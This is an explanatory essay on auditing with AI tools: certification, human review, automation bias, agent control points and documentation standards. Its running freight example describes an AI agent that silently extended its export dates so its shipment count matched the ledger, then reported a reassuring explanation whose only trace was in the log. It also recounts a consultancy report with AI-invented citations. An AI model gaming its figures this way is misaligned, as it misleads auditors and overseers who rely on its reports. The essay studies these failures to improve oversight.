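A better approach is to test the tool on contracts known to contain refund clauses, in varied wording. If it finds the clause in 59 out of 59, it probably misses fewer than 5% of clauses like those. The auditor can't draw this test set from the company's own contracts without knowing which of them contain the clause, so somebody has to prepare it beforehand.

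### How firms test a tool in advance

Audit firms do this preparation when they certify a tool, which means establishing that it works well enough for its intended use. The FRC links certification to the firm's duty to run a quality management system that gives reasonable assurance that its audits meet professional standards. It describes three main parts:

1. **Evaluate the inputs.** The firm usually cannot see the data that a supplier used to train a model, so it concentrates on the instructions written for the tool and on whether the tool's reference material is complete, accurate and relevant.
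2. **Evaluate the design.** The firm considers whether the parts of the tool fit together in a way that should give good output consistently. Suppliers may not reveal how their components work, though another organisation may be able to give assurance about them.
3. **Test the output.** The firm runs ordinary cases, unusual ones, a wide variety of others, and cases that target known weaknesses such as overconfidence. The less the firm knows about the inputs and the design, the more it has to rely on these tests.

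Each certification covers one kind of use, so a firm that defines the use broadly needs fewer certifications, but each takes more work. The FRC suggests repeating the process when an update materially changes the tool's performance, when staff want to use it for a materially different purpose, when problems appear, when the rules change, or after a set time. Between certifications, the firm can monitor the output for patterns of failure. It can also start with a few audit teams, who often carry out the normal procedures in full alongside the tool so that the results can be compared.

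The FRC asks for *appropriate confidence*, which depends on the intended use, and sets no pass mark. A firm builds that confidence from the tool's design, certification, staff training and rules, and human review, and relying more on one can justify relying less on another. For example, the FRC accepts lighter review when a tool performs consistently well in tests and its users know how to use it. If staff write their own prompts, central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, so the auditor may need to review its output more thoroughly.

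This flexibility is sensible, but it could let a firm excuse weakness in either testing or review by pointing to the other. The FRC offers some protection by requiring that the methodology not overstate how persuasive an AI procedure's output is. A stricter firm could write down the share of errors it expects each safeguard to catch, then test those figures.

### Test the tool or check each output?

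Testing in advance has large advantages for narrow tasks that auditors repeat many times. The firm knows the right answers, so it can measure omissions as well as errors. A firm with thousands of audits can also test far more cases than is realistic for a single team, such as the 299 cases with no errors needed to show that an error rate is below 1%.

The cost depends on how often auditors use the tool. Suppose that certification takes 300 hours and cuts the time to check each output from two hours to half an hour. The firm recovers its time after 200 uses:

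300 ÷ 1.5 = 200

If a model update then requires 150 hours of new tests, the firm needs another 100 uses to recover that time. Certification is therefore more attractive for a tool that reads invoices every day than for one that explains a few unusual cost increases a year.

Checking an individual output can show the auditor whether that output is wrong, while a tested error rate only measures how often the tool is wrong. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases and a firm uses it 5,000 times a year, about 50 outputs will be wrong. The company's records may also be unlike any in the tests. For example, a freight tool could pass hundreds of tests in which someone supplied a file with the right dates, then fail when it chooses the dates itself.

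The best mix of advance testing and checks during the audit depends on the kind of claim. When a tool copies amounts from invoices, testing it in advance and checking a sample in each audit may well be enough. A causal explanation depends on facts about one company in one year, and test results from other companies provide little evidence about it, so the auditor should check the explanation itself. Certification is evidence about the tool, so in both cases the auditor still needs sufficient appropriate evidence about the company's accounts.

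The international rules similarly divide the work between the firm and the individual audit. ISQM 1, the IAASB's standard on quality management, makes the firm responsible for the technology it provides, while ISA 220 deals with quality on each audit. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (February 2026) summarised discussions with 243 participants, who considered these standards a strong foundation but wanted more practical clarity and more consistency in how firms and regulators apply them to new tools.

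The IAASB responded on 11 November with the first of four guides. Guide 1 explains what an AI-enabled tool is, the stages of its life, the responsibilities of the firm and the audit team, and how a firm can identify and assess the risks. The guide to firms' work before they deploy a tool should follow in January or February 2027, and one on its use and oversight during an audit in April or May, according to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*. Until then, the FRC's description of certification gives more detailed help to firms deciding how to test a tool.

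Under the draft ISA 500 and its appendix on technological tools, an AI output must meet the same tests of relevance and reliability as other information. The drafts also change the definition of substantive procedures so that it "includes" tests of details and substantive analytical procedures, where it now "comprises" them. That leaves room for techniques that fit neither category, such as a tool that compares every shipment with its contract and invoice. The new definition doesn't specify how much evidence such a technique provides.

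### The final check on the whole

After testing the parts, the auditor has to conclude whether the evidence is enough overall, as the existing ISA 330 requires. AUASB explains that the August 2026 draft would split this requirement in two. A new "stand-back" evaluation in ISA 330 would cover the evidence from further audit procedures, the tests the auditor carries out in response to assessed risks. The overall conclusion on all the evidence would move to ISA 700, the standard on forming an opinion and reporting.

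The IAASB wants the stand-back, together with stronger documentation, to make up for dropping the duty to perform substantive procedures on every material class of transactions. An auditor who skipped a test would have to be able to show that the remaining evidence addressed the risk.

For freight, the auditor can do this by matching the evidence to each assertion. Proofs of delivery support the claim that the shipments took place. The carriers' records and a selection of December shipments traced to invoices support completeness. The contracts and the dispatch log support the amount, to within £14,000, and the shipment dates on the invoices show which costs belong to the year. All of this evidence comes from sources other than the freight account, and most of it from people outside the finance team.

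The tests so far do not cover presentation. They would not show whether the freight account contains the right kinds of cost, or whether somebody has moved freight into another account. The £14,000 difference makes a large net transfer unlikely, though two errors in opposite directions could offset each other. The auditor can read the manual entries in the account and check what is recorded in the neighbouring accounts.

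## Review the work without deferring to the machine

People have to test the freight claim, and they make mistakes too. The junior auditor who started the tool on 3 February reads its sentence first. A manager reviews the junior's work, and the partner who signs the audit report relies on both. If each of them assumes that someone else has checked the 12%, all three will have seen the claim without anyone testing it.

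### The partner remains responsible

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220* (2021) makes the engagement partner ultimately responsible. The partner can assign procedures to other team members, but must take responsibility for directing, supervising and reviewing their work.

An AI tool cannot take on any of this responsibility. The standard defines the team as the individuals who perform audit procedures, and it treats software as a resource, like a checklist or a manual. It also lists automation bias as something that can weaken an auditor's scepticism.

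The partner must review the documents on significant matters and judgements, though not the whole file, and determine by the date of the audit report that the team has sufficient appropriate evidence. The standard normally allows the partner to rely on the firm's development and maintenance of its software instead of testing an approved tool, but only until the team learns that something is wrong. Once the team has seen in the tool's log that the tool adjusted its dates to fit the ledger, the partner has to tell the firm promptly, since other teams may be using the same tool.

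The US rules are similar. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, help from other team members "does not replace or reduce" the partner's responsibility. Reviewers must evaluate whether the team performed and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. A filed copy of the freight tool's answer might meet the first requirement, but it fails the other two because a shipment count derived from the ledger cannot show whether the ledger is right.

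AS 1201 also ties the amount of supervision to each person's knowledge, skill and ability, which AI tools may make harder to judge. A reviewer can often tell from a junior's own draft which parts the junior did not understand, but a language model writes fluently about every part. Asking the junior to explain the calculation in person is a quick way to check their understanding.

### What a reviewer needs to know

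The FRC's AI guidance says that reviewers need to be competent enough to spot faults in the output. Audit and accounting knowledge may be enough for some tools, while others need a specialist. An experiment with non-specialists shows how important it is to know the rules.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online to check figures from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

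| Type of planted error | Share that participants caught |
|---|---:|
| Typing error, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules on what counts | 31% |

Participants missed most of the third type even though the rules that gave the answer were at the bottom of every screen. Lack of knowledge also led them to reject correct figures. In one table the AI's figure was right, but recognizing this took some knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

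The freight example contains errors of both the second and third types. The 6,000 extra shipments are real but come from the wrong period, which a careful reader could notice from the dates. The treatment of the £180,000 of January invoices breaks the accounting rule that a delivery's cost belongs to the year of the delivery. A reviewer who compared each invoice with its ledger entry but didn't know or apply that rule would find that they all matched.

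Auditors should do much better on accounting rules than the participants did. But if a team lacks the relevant knowledge, a second reviewer from the same team may add little, because both reviewers are likely to miss the same errors.

### When reviewers trust the machine too much

Experiments with online workers may exaggerate automation bias, because the workers have little reason to be careful. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks suited to their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

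Specialists can also defer to AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. Everyone saw the same work, but some read that an AI had scored it and others that a person had. The participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The researchers measured how much unfairness remained after the teachers revised the score. When the original score was too harsh, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger under the AI label, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For example, if teachers left an average of 10 marks uncorrected when they thought a person had scored the work, they would leave about 12 when they thought an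 AI had.

A study of recruitment found a much stronger effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of particular races. Without advice, their choices showed little bias. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its picks around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Comparing CVs leaves more room for opinion than checking a freight bill, so the figure probably overstates how often auditors would follow an AI when checking a ledger. It may be more accurate for judgements such as whether a cost looks "reasonable".

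Confident AI output can also reduce the effort people make, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. This is sensible if the AI's stated confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but with text from a language model it may not be. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that the probability a model assigns to its words is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct.

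Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive as tools become more reliable. Suppose each review takes 20 minutes. If the tool is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer who catches every error finds one about every three hours. If it is wrong one time in 200, the reviewer finds one about every 67 hours. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Some organisations might then rationally prefer a less reliable system, or none. An audit firm can instead concentrate its reviewers on the outputs where a mistake could be material.

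### When auditors trust it too little

Agarwal and colleagues also found the opposite error. Overall, participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident about their own information. Experienced auditors can make a similar mistake.

*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which auditors assessed a discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a value today. A lower rate gives a higher value, so an income of £1m a year for ever is worth £10m at 10% and £12.5m at 8%. The company's managers had proposed an aggressive rate, and a valuation specialist said so. Every auditor received the same conclusion from an equally qualified specialist, but some read that the specialist had relied heavily on AI and others that they had used it less.

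Before the task, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skills, which often included data analysis and IT, while others wrote about their strongest. When a specialist's advice relied heavily on AI, the auditors who had written about their weaknesses gave it less weight and thought the specialist less competent. They therefore accepted more aggressive estimates from management. Those who had written about their strengths did not show this effect.

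According to Moone (2026), who wrote about the work for the researchers' university, the participants came from several major audit firms in the Netherlands and answered on paper, in person. In the second experiment, auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than a neutral third group, who had written about their commute.

Both articles report the direction of the effects without their size. The specialist was right every time, so the experiments cannot show whether the writing exercise helps auditors tell good advice from bad or just makes them more receptive to all of it. A firm that wanted to use the exercise should first try it with some wrong advice mixed in. The experiments do establish that rejecting a machine's answer is not the same as being sceptical, because the auditors who distrusted the AI ended up trusting the managers, who had more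 reason to mislead them.

### Which remedies work

A specific warning from a supervisor seems to help. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment in which auditors' judgements depended partly on how sophisticated they thought a data analysis tool was. This effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had not been sensitive enough to evidence of misstatement. A warning about a particular weakness is probably more useful than a general reminder to be sceptical, which staff may have heard many times.

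Extra paperwork can make reviewers miss more errors. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged an error. They flagged fewer figures than the other participants and let more wrong ones through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, although this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. In an audit, missing a material error is usually far worse than making an unnecessary check, so fewer false alarms don't make up for the missed errors.

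The problem may be that accepting an answer took one click while rejecting it took work. A firm could require a reason for either decision, as *Think Before You Accept* (2026) did with 65 students judging AI suggestions about their writing. The study mixed four flawed suggestions with four sound ones, and a firm could test its reviewers the same way. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that compulsory checks can become a formality. A reviewer could just write "looks reasonable", so the form should ask which record they opened.

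In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a 75p bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference, though it may have been too small to matter. Showing people three wrong answers at the start also did not make them more careful afterwards. Participants who were sceptical about AI before the task caught more errors, but fewer than half of all participants answered the questions about their attitudes, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

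### How to review a finished output

A useful review starts before the reviewer reads the output. In the freight example, the manager could first write down what would make the recorded cost wrong, such as bills in the wrong year, missing bills or a change in price. This takes five minutes. The tool's sentence covers none of these possibilities, and a manager who reads it first is more likely to check only whether the two 12% figures match. The FRC suggests forming an independent view of some or all of an output, for instance by listing the risks in an audit before looking at the AI's list.

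Forming a view first carries a risk. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* notes that people can become more attached to a view that was mistaken from the start, and the overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues found suggests the same. The reviewer should therefore write down what would change their mind. For example, a manager who expects that prices stayed flat can write that a new carrier contract would show otherwise, and then look for one.

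Next, the reviewer should check every surprising or important claim against its sources. Many reviewers check the surprising ones by instinct. But nothing in the freight sentence is surprising, because the tool had made the two percentages agree, so a reviewer who checked only surprising claims would have passed it. The number of shipments needs checking because the whole explanation depends on it.

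Finally, the reviewer should look for what is missing, starting with the list they made at the beginning. If the output doesn't mention a price change, prices may have stayed the same, or the tool may not have checked them. The reviewer can also ask what the tool did not have access to. If nobody gave it the carriers' contracts, the absence of a price change from its output is not evidence that prices stayed the same.

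Some evidence supports keeping people in charge of this kind of work. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of checking whether published social science results can be reproduced. Teams of people with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. Checking research partly resembles auditing, since both involve going back to the data behind a claim. However, models have improved quickly, so the ranking may not last.

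### How to oversee an agent while it works

The FRC distinguishes reviewing a final output from overseeing an agent as it works. Oversight takes place at *control points*, where the agent stops and a person reads an intermediate result, authorises the next action or chooses a different one. A control point can occur when a certain result is ready, when the agent is about to take a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time or activity.

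The freight tool's mistake would have been much easier to catch if the tool had needed approval to change the dates of its export. An auditor would have seen a request to add two weeks of the next year and could have asked why. Once the sentence was finished, the only sign of the change was in the log.

Too many control points are as bad as too few. An agent that asks for approval of each of 200 tool calls, at 30 seconds each, takes up 100 minutes of the auditor's time, and the auditor will probably stop reading the requests long before the end. For an explanation of a cost increase, three kinds of event seem worth a stop:

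- The agent asks for the recorded balance before it has produced its own figure.
- It changes a date range or filter, or discards a result.
- It is about to write its conclusion.

Ordinary software should trigger these stops, because an instruction to ask when unsure would not have helped with freight. Extending the dates solved the tool's problem, so it had no obvious reason to ask. The request should also show the actual query, since an agent's summary might read "refined the export" when the query adds three weeks.

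A control point only works if the person there understands the task. The FRC counts poor decisions at control points as a separate cause of faulty output, and says these decisions can result from, for example, automation bias or gaps in technical knowledge. An early stop does have one clear advantage over a final review, since the agent has not yet built on the mistake.

### The Deloitte report for the Australian government

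In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report examined the IT system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. It was a consulting report, not an audit of accounts, although its title included the term "assurance review".

Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors, including citations of other non-existent research and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, and alerted the press.

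According to the department, Deloitte reviewed the report and confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect. In early October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It told the Associated Press that the matter "has been resolved directly with the client", but did not answer when asked whether AI had caused the errors.

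The department said that the substance and recommendations had not changed. But Rudge told the *Guardian* that the new version replaced single invented references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original statements were not based on any particular source. His argument is strong, because a conclusion that stays the same when its evidence is removed probably did not depend on that evidence.

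Checking whether the source exists, the first step with any citation, would have caught the invented book in a minute or two. Checking the quotation would have taken slightly longer, because the reviewer would have had to open the judgment and search for the words. Neither check requires knowledge of AI. Rudge's knowledge of the field helped him decide where to look, and a reviewer without it would have had to check the references one by one.

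### "A human reviewed it"

A report like Deloitte's would normally pass through several people before publication, and several people sign off on an audit file too. ISA 220's guidance accepts sign-offs as evidence that somebody reviewed the working papers, but they don't show whether the papers are right, or whether the reviewer checked the sources or only skimmed the summary.

The standard also says the partner documents the date and extent of the review. For an AI output, the extent is the useful part. If the manager writes "Reviewed AI analysis of freight, agreed" next to the tool's sentence, a later reader can't tell whether the manager opened the shipping file, so the note adds nothing to the evidence about freight.

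Suppose the manager had instead written: "Compared the export's dates with the ledger period. Export runs to 21 January, so the count includes 6,000 shipments from next year. Returned to preparer." Anyone who doubts this can check the dates in the export.

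## Record the work so that another auditor can follow it

The manager's note about the export dates is useful because someone who hadn't worked on the audit could repeat the check. Auditing standards set a similar test for the whole audit file, which records the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached.

### The experienced auditor

ISA 230 requires audit documentation that lets an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the nature, timing and extent of the procedures, their results, and the evidence the team obtained. That auditor must also be able to understand significant matters, the conclusions on them and the main judgements behind those conclusions. Hong Kong's accounting institute, the HKICPA, reproduces this test in its own edition, *Audit Documentation*.

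In the UK edition, the FRC defines an experienced auditor as someone, inside or outside the firm, with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of auditing, the standards, the company's business environment and the accounting issues in its industry. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* has a similar definition for the US, and its test also requires the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

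Neither definition includes knowledge of AI. A file that says only "ran the agent at default settings" could therefore fail the test even if every specialist in the firm would understand it. A sentence or two on what the tool does is usually enough, because the reader has to understand the audit work, not the mathematics of a language model.

The test also requires only that the reader can understand the work, not reproduce all of it. This helps with language models, which may give different answers to the same prompt. A file that contains the tool's answer, the data behind it and the auditor's checks can pass even if the supplier has since withdrawn the model.

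How much to document depends on the risk of misstatement, the amount of judgement involved and the importance of the evidence. Under the PCAOB's rules, if a team's file doesn't show that it did enough work, the team needs other persuasive evidence, and an oral explanation alone doesn't count. A manager therefore can't make up for an incomplete note about an AI tool by telling an inspector a year later how carefully the team examined it.

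### Which firms have 14 days

US auditors must finish their procedures and reviews before they release the audit report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file.

The PCAOB introduced this limit in two stages:

| Audit firm | Fiscal years beginning on or after | First audit of a calendar-year company |
|---|---|---|
| Issued audit reports for more than 100 issuers (broadly, companies with securities on US markets) during 2024 | 15 December 2024 | 2025 |
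| Every other firm registered with the PCAOB | 15 December 2025 | 2026 |

Further amendments to AS 1215 take effect on 15 December 2026, but the 14-day limit already applies. ISA 230's guidance ordinarily allows up to 60 days after the date of the auditor's report.

US firms must keep the file for seven years. After the 14 days they may add to it if they record the date, the preparer's name and the reason, but they may not remove anything. An AI supplier may keep records for a much shorter time. If it deleted chat histories after 30 days, the record of a run on 3 February would be gone by early March, so the team should save the log as soon as it runs the tool.

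### What the firm keeps and what goes on the file

The FRC's June 2025 guidance on documenting AI tools, *AI in audit*, divides the records between a central set that the firm keeps for all its audits and the file for each audit.

| Subject | Central record | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | What it does, its objective and the broad type of technology | A brief explanation, and whether the tool helped to assess risk, obtain evidence or both |
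| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | The version of the tool and of the model |
| Set-up | The choice of model, its training, and the source of any data for training or testing | Any changes the team made to the configuration, and the data and prompts it entered |
| Suitability | The criteria for using the tool | The team's assessment against those criteria, including how it made sure the data were complete and accurate |
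| Approval | The main steps in certification, and who oversees the tool | Evidence that the firm approved the tool for this audit |
| Output | Training on how to interpret it and avoid automation bias | How the team used it to reach a judgement or plan more work |

The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the documentation it can keep centrally. If the firm has approved the tool for every audit, the central record of that approval is enough. If software lets staff open only the latest approved version, the firm can document that control centrally instead of having each team record the version number. An unusual tool, or an unusual use of a common one, needs more documentation in the audit file.

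AS 1215 also lets firms keep central records on matters such as staff training and auditor independence, provided the audit file refers to them. It doesn't mention AI tools, but a US firm could reasonably keep its test results for a tool in the same way. Records of what the tool did on a particular audit still belong in that audit's file.

An independent assurance report may replace some of the central records for a tool from an outside supplier. When a supplier updates its tool continuously without version numbers, the firm has to document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable.

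The guidance isn't binding, and the FRC says it will assess firms only against the standards. It also warns that too much documentation takes time away from better uses.

An example in the guidance shows what a team might record when a tool's output is odd. A fictional audit firm uses an AI tool to find unusual journals (entries in a company's ledger) that might be fraudulent. The tool flags several journals because their values are uncommon for journals with that description. The team finds that the values are correct, then realises that the unusual journals may be others with the same description, which the tool did not flag. These turn out to be genuine transactions with the wrong description. The team records why it concluded that none of the journals was fraudulent, and why it believes the wrong descriptions are limited to these journals.

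That record is more useful than the list of flagged journals because a later reader can see where the tool's selection went wrong and what the team did about it.

The FRC's guidance seems too permissive about tools that a team runs several times. It leaves it to professional judgement whether to document the key aspects of every run or only the last one. In the freight example, the tool's first export of this year's shipments had 106,000 rows and its last had 112,000. A team that kept only the last would have no record on its file of the 106,000 figure, which disproves the claim. Discarded runs take up little space, and the team can save them all in one log.

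### When a research tool needs less documentation

An auditor might use a language model to research the company's business environment while assessing risks. If the auditor has checked all the outputs against the cited sources, the FRC thinks it may well be appropriate to document less about the tool, because it then matters less that AI was involved.

This is sound for the statements themselves. If the tool's output includes the claim that fuel duty rose in March and the auditor has read the official notice, the notice is the evidence. The tool was used like a search engine, and few auditors would document which version of one they used.

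Keeping the sources for each claim doesn't show what the tool left out. Suppose the tool lists five changes that affected carriers' costs during the year, each with a correct citation, but misses a sixth, a new port charge. The auditor checks all five and files the sources. A later reader can't tell whether the team considered port charges and dismissed them or didn't know about them. If the file also contains the prompt, the date and the sources the tool searched, the reader might notice that the tool had searched only news about road haulage.

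The auditor can write less about the model but should still record the search. A full record matters most when the auditor relies on a list being complete, or on a report that the tool found nothing, because checking citations cannot support either conclusion. The auditor should also save copies of web pages, which may change long before the seven-year retention period ends.

The freight sentence shows how a team could misuse the exception. Because its two citations match their records, a hurried auditor might describe the output as checked to source and throw away the log. But the FRC requires the auditor to have checked *all* the outputs, and most of the sentence has no citation. The tool also did more than research, since it chose the dates and calculated the percentages.

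### A model entry for freight

This is how the auditor might document the work on freight, with the detailed lists and the tool's log attached.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Test whether recorded freight cost of £5,600,000 is complete, correct in amount and in the right year. Performance materiality £150,000. Threshold for differences £120,000. |
| Tool | Firm's analysis tool, version 4.2, default settings. It uses a language model to write queries, run them and explain the results. Approved for planning questions only (central register). |
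| Data and prompt | Freight account and shipping system on 3 February. Prompt: "Explain the change in freight cost." Log, exported files and their fingerprints attached. |
| Output | "Freight cost rose 12% to £5.6m because shipments rose 12%, so the recorded amount is reasonable." |
| Reliance on the output | None. The tool calculated a target of 112,000 shipments from the ledger, then extended its export to 21 January to reach it. Its first export, for the ledger period, had 106,000 rows. Told the firm's technology team on 5 February. |
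| Shipments | Dispatch log for the ledger period: 106,000. Numbers run from 400,001 to 506,040. Agreed the 40 missing numbers to the list of cancelled shipments, and found no carrier bills for them. Last year's log: 100,000. |
| Deliveries | Compared every 2,000th number in the log, starting with 401,000 (53 shipments), with proof of delivery. No differences. |
| Expectation | 106,000 × £51 = £5,406,000. Read all four carriers' contracts for the rate and found no surcharges. |
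| Difference | £194,000, above the threshold. Invoices posted to December after the year end include £180,000 for January shipments. Remaining £14,000 accepted as below the threshold. |
| Missing costs | Traced 59 random collections from the carriers' records to the dispatch log, and 30 shipments from 18 to 31 December to recorded invoices. Found all of them. |
| Conclusion | Freight cost and the amount owed to carriers are each £180,000 too high. Asked the company to correct both. Testing other bills and sales around the year end for the same mistake. This work does not cover whether all the costs belong under freight. |
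| Preparer | A.K., finished 17 February. |
| Reviewer | R.D., 19 February. Compared the export's dates with the ledger period, recalculated the expectation, and read ten of the January invoices. |

Most of this entry would be the same if nobody had used AI, because the team did not rely on the tool's sentence as evidence. The evidence comes from the log, the contracts and the invoices, so the file has to document the work done on them.

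A wrong answer from the tool belongs in the file even if nobody relied on it. AS 1215 requires the file to include information the auditor has identified on a significant matter that contradicts the final conclusion. The tool's statement that £5.6m is reasonable contradicts the conclusion that it is £180,000 too high, and the standard counts accumulated misstatements as significant matters. Next year's team will also read the file while planning its work, and should know that the tool can adjust its dates to fit the ledger.

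The US wording may leave a gap because it refers to information that the auditor "has identified". If the team had accepted the tool's answer without opening the log, it could argue that it had never identified the 106,000-row export, even though the export was in its own records. Saving the whole log addresses this by letting a reviewer or inspector find what the team missed.

The rows on deliveries and missing costs describe how the auditor chose the items. AS 1215 requires auditors to identify the items when they inspect documents. For a systematic sample, they only need to give the source, the starting point and the interval. The entry gives these details, so a reader could pick the same 53 shipments from the dispatch log. For the random collections and the December shipments, the attached lists need to contain each item's number.

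### "AI analysis reviewed, no exceptions"

A poor entry might consist of that one line. It doesn't identify the analysis, tool, data or reviewer, and it has no date.

"No exceptions" is the worst part, because it sounds like the result of a test. An exception is an item that fails a comparison, such as a shipment without proof of delivery. The note doesn't include a comparison, so a reader can't tell what would have counted as an exception, and the phrase would be equally true if nobody had checked anything.

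A longer note can have the same fault:

> We obtained an AI-enabled analysis of freight cost, evaluated the output with appropriate professional scepticism, and concluded that the balance is reasonable.

This note reads much better but gives an experienced auditor almost no more information. Firms may see more notes like it as tools begin to draft working papers. The FRC's guidance covers drafting tools separately and suggests that the file may not need to mention them, as long as an experienced auditor can understand the basis for the audit report without that information.

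Using an AI tool to tidy the wording of a note is reasonable. Using it to describe the procedures is riskier, because a language model can write a convincing account of a test that nobody performed. AS 1215 requires the file to clearly demonstrate that the work was performed. Recording item numbers helps because a reviewer can pick shipment 401,000 from the list and ask to see its proof of delivery.

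### What regulators have reported

Regulators have published little about how work with AI appears in real audit files. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), whose members inspect audit firms in many countries, released its latest report on technology on 20 April 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *International Forum Of Independent Audit Regulators Published The New Report* (2026). For its previous report, in 2025, IFIAR surveyed its members about their inspection findings and asked the largest audit networks about their tools.

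*IFIAR* (2026), by the South African legislation website acts.co.za, summarises the new report. According to the summary, firms must not let a tool's output replace the necessary challenge of the work, and IFIAR encourages them to have a formal system for managing technology risks. The website itself advises auditors to keep documented evidence of their scepticism when they review AI-generated findings. The row in the model entry on why the team rejected the tool's output would be such evidence, but a sentence declaring that the auditor was sceptical would not.

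IFIAR's warning is plausible, but it doesn't show whether poor notes on AI are common or confined to a few firms. IFIAR (2026) describes its observations as insights from information shared with it, not as a comprehensive assessment of the tools or how well they work.

### Does AI need its own rules?

Little has been published about real audit files, so both sides of the debate over AI rules rely largely on predictions. The IAASB has chosen general principles. The AUASB's summary of the August 2026 drafts lists no new documentation requirement in ISA 500. The IAASB's proposals for stronger documentation are in the draft ISA 330.

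In the United States, the PCAOB asked for comments on its priorities in March 2026 and again in June. EY wrote that it saw no need for "broad or prescriptive standard setting" at this time, because technology is changing so quickly, and that the Board should continue its research and monitoring. Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* quotes EY's letter and another firm's request for an AI task force. That firm thought the Board might eventually change its standards or explain in some other way how they apply to new technology.

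The FRC's guidance contains a good example for EY's side. Auditors could not follow a seemingly harmless rule that every file must contain the tool's version number if suppliers update the tool continuously without numbering the versions. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 would also have missed much of what matters about agents, such as which actions they took and which results they discarded.

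Some of the calls for more detail come from inside the PCAOB. Christina Ho, then a member of its board, said in November 2025 that firms needed clear guidance on validating AI models, documentation and quality control, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The PCAOB's *Leading with clarity* (2025), a speech to its advisory group that autumn, argued that ambiguity discourages firms from innovating because it creates a compliance risk. It called for agile standard-setting, in which interested parties test standards before they are formally adopted.

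According to *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, from California's society of accountants, CalCPA, most audit firms believe that existing standards let them use AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed it. CPA Practice Advisor's *How the PCAOB Can Promote Technology Use in Auditing* reported that a working group advising the PCAOB on technology recommended standardising the technology for audit documentation. Standard fields would make files easier to search and compare, but an auditor could still enter "no exceptions" as the result without recording the evidence for it.

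The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Ho asked for principles-based guidance, not a detailed rulebook, and EY objected to broad or prescriptive standards, which leaves room for guidance. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030* lists clear guidance on the practical use of AI among five general themes in the 71 letters that answered the March request.

Regulators and professional bodies have also mostly produced guidance. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), whose Auditing Standards Board writes the standards for audits of private US companies, issued a practice aid on companies' use of AI in their accounts and auditors' use of it (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Auditors should find out early in an audit how far the company relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the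 business. In November the FRC added guidance on how firms can stay independent when they use technology (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

The PCAOB is further behind. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) listed a research project on technology-based tools among the PCAOB's plans in May. That project may lead to a new standard, guidance, or only more research. By mid-November the PCAOB still had no standard-setting project specific to AI, although its projects on fraud and going concern may consider technology. The staff guidance on "super intelligence" was only planned.

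A general test is enough to rule out a record such as "AI analysis reviewed, no exceptions", so a special rule for AI would add little there. More detailed guidance would help where careful auditors could disagree, such as on whether to keep discarded runs. The PCAOB staff could settle that question by asking auditors to keep every run that produced a figure for the claim they are testing. This instruction doesn't depend on the type of software, so it should still apply when the tools change.
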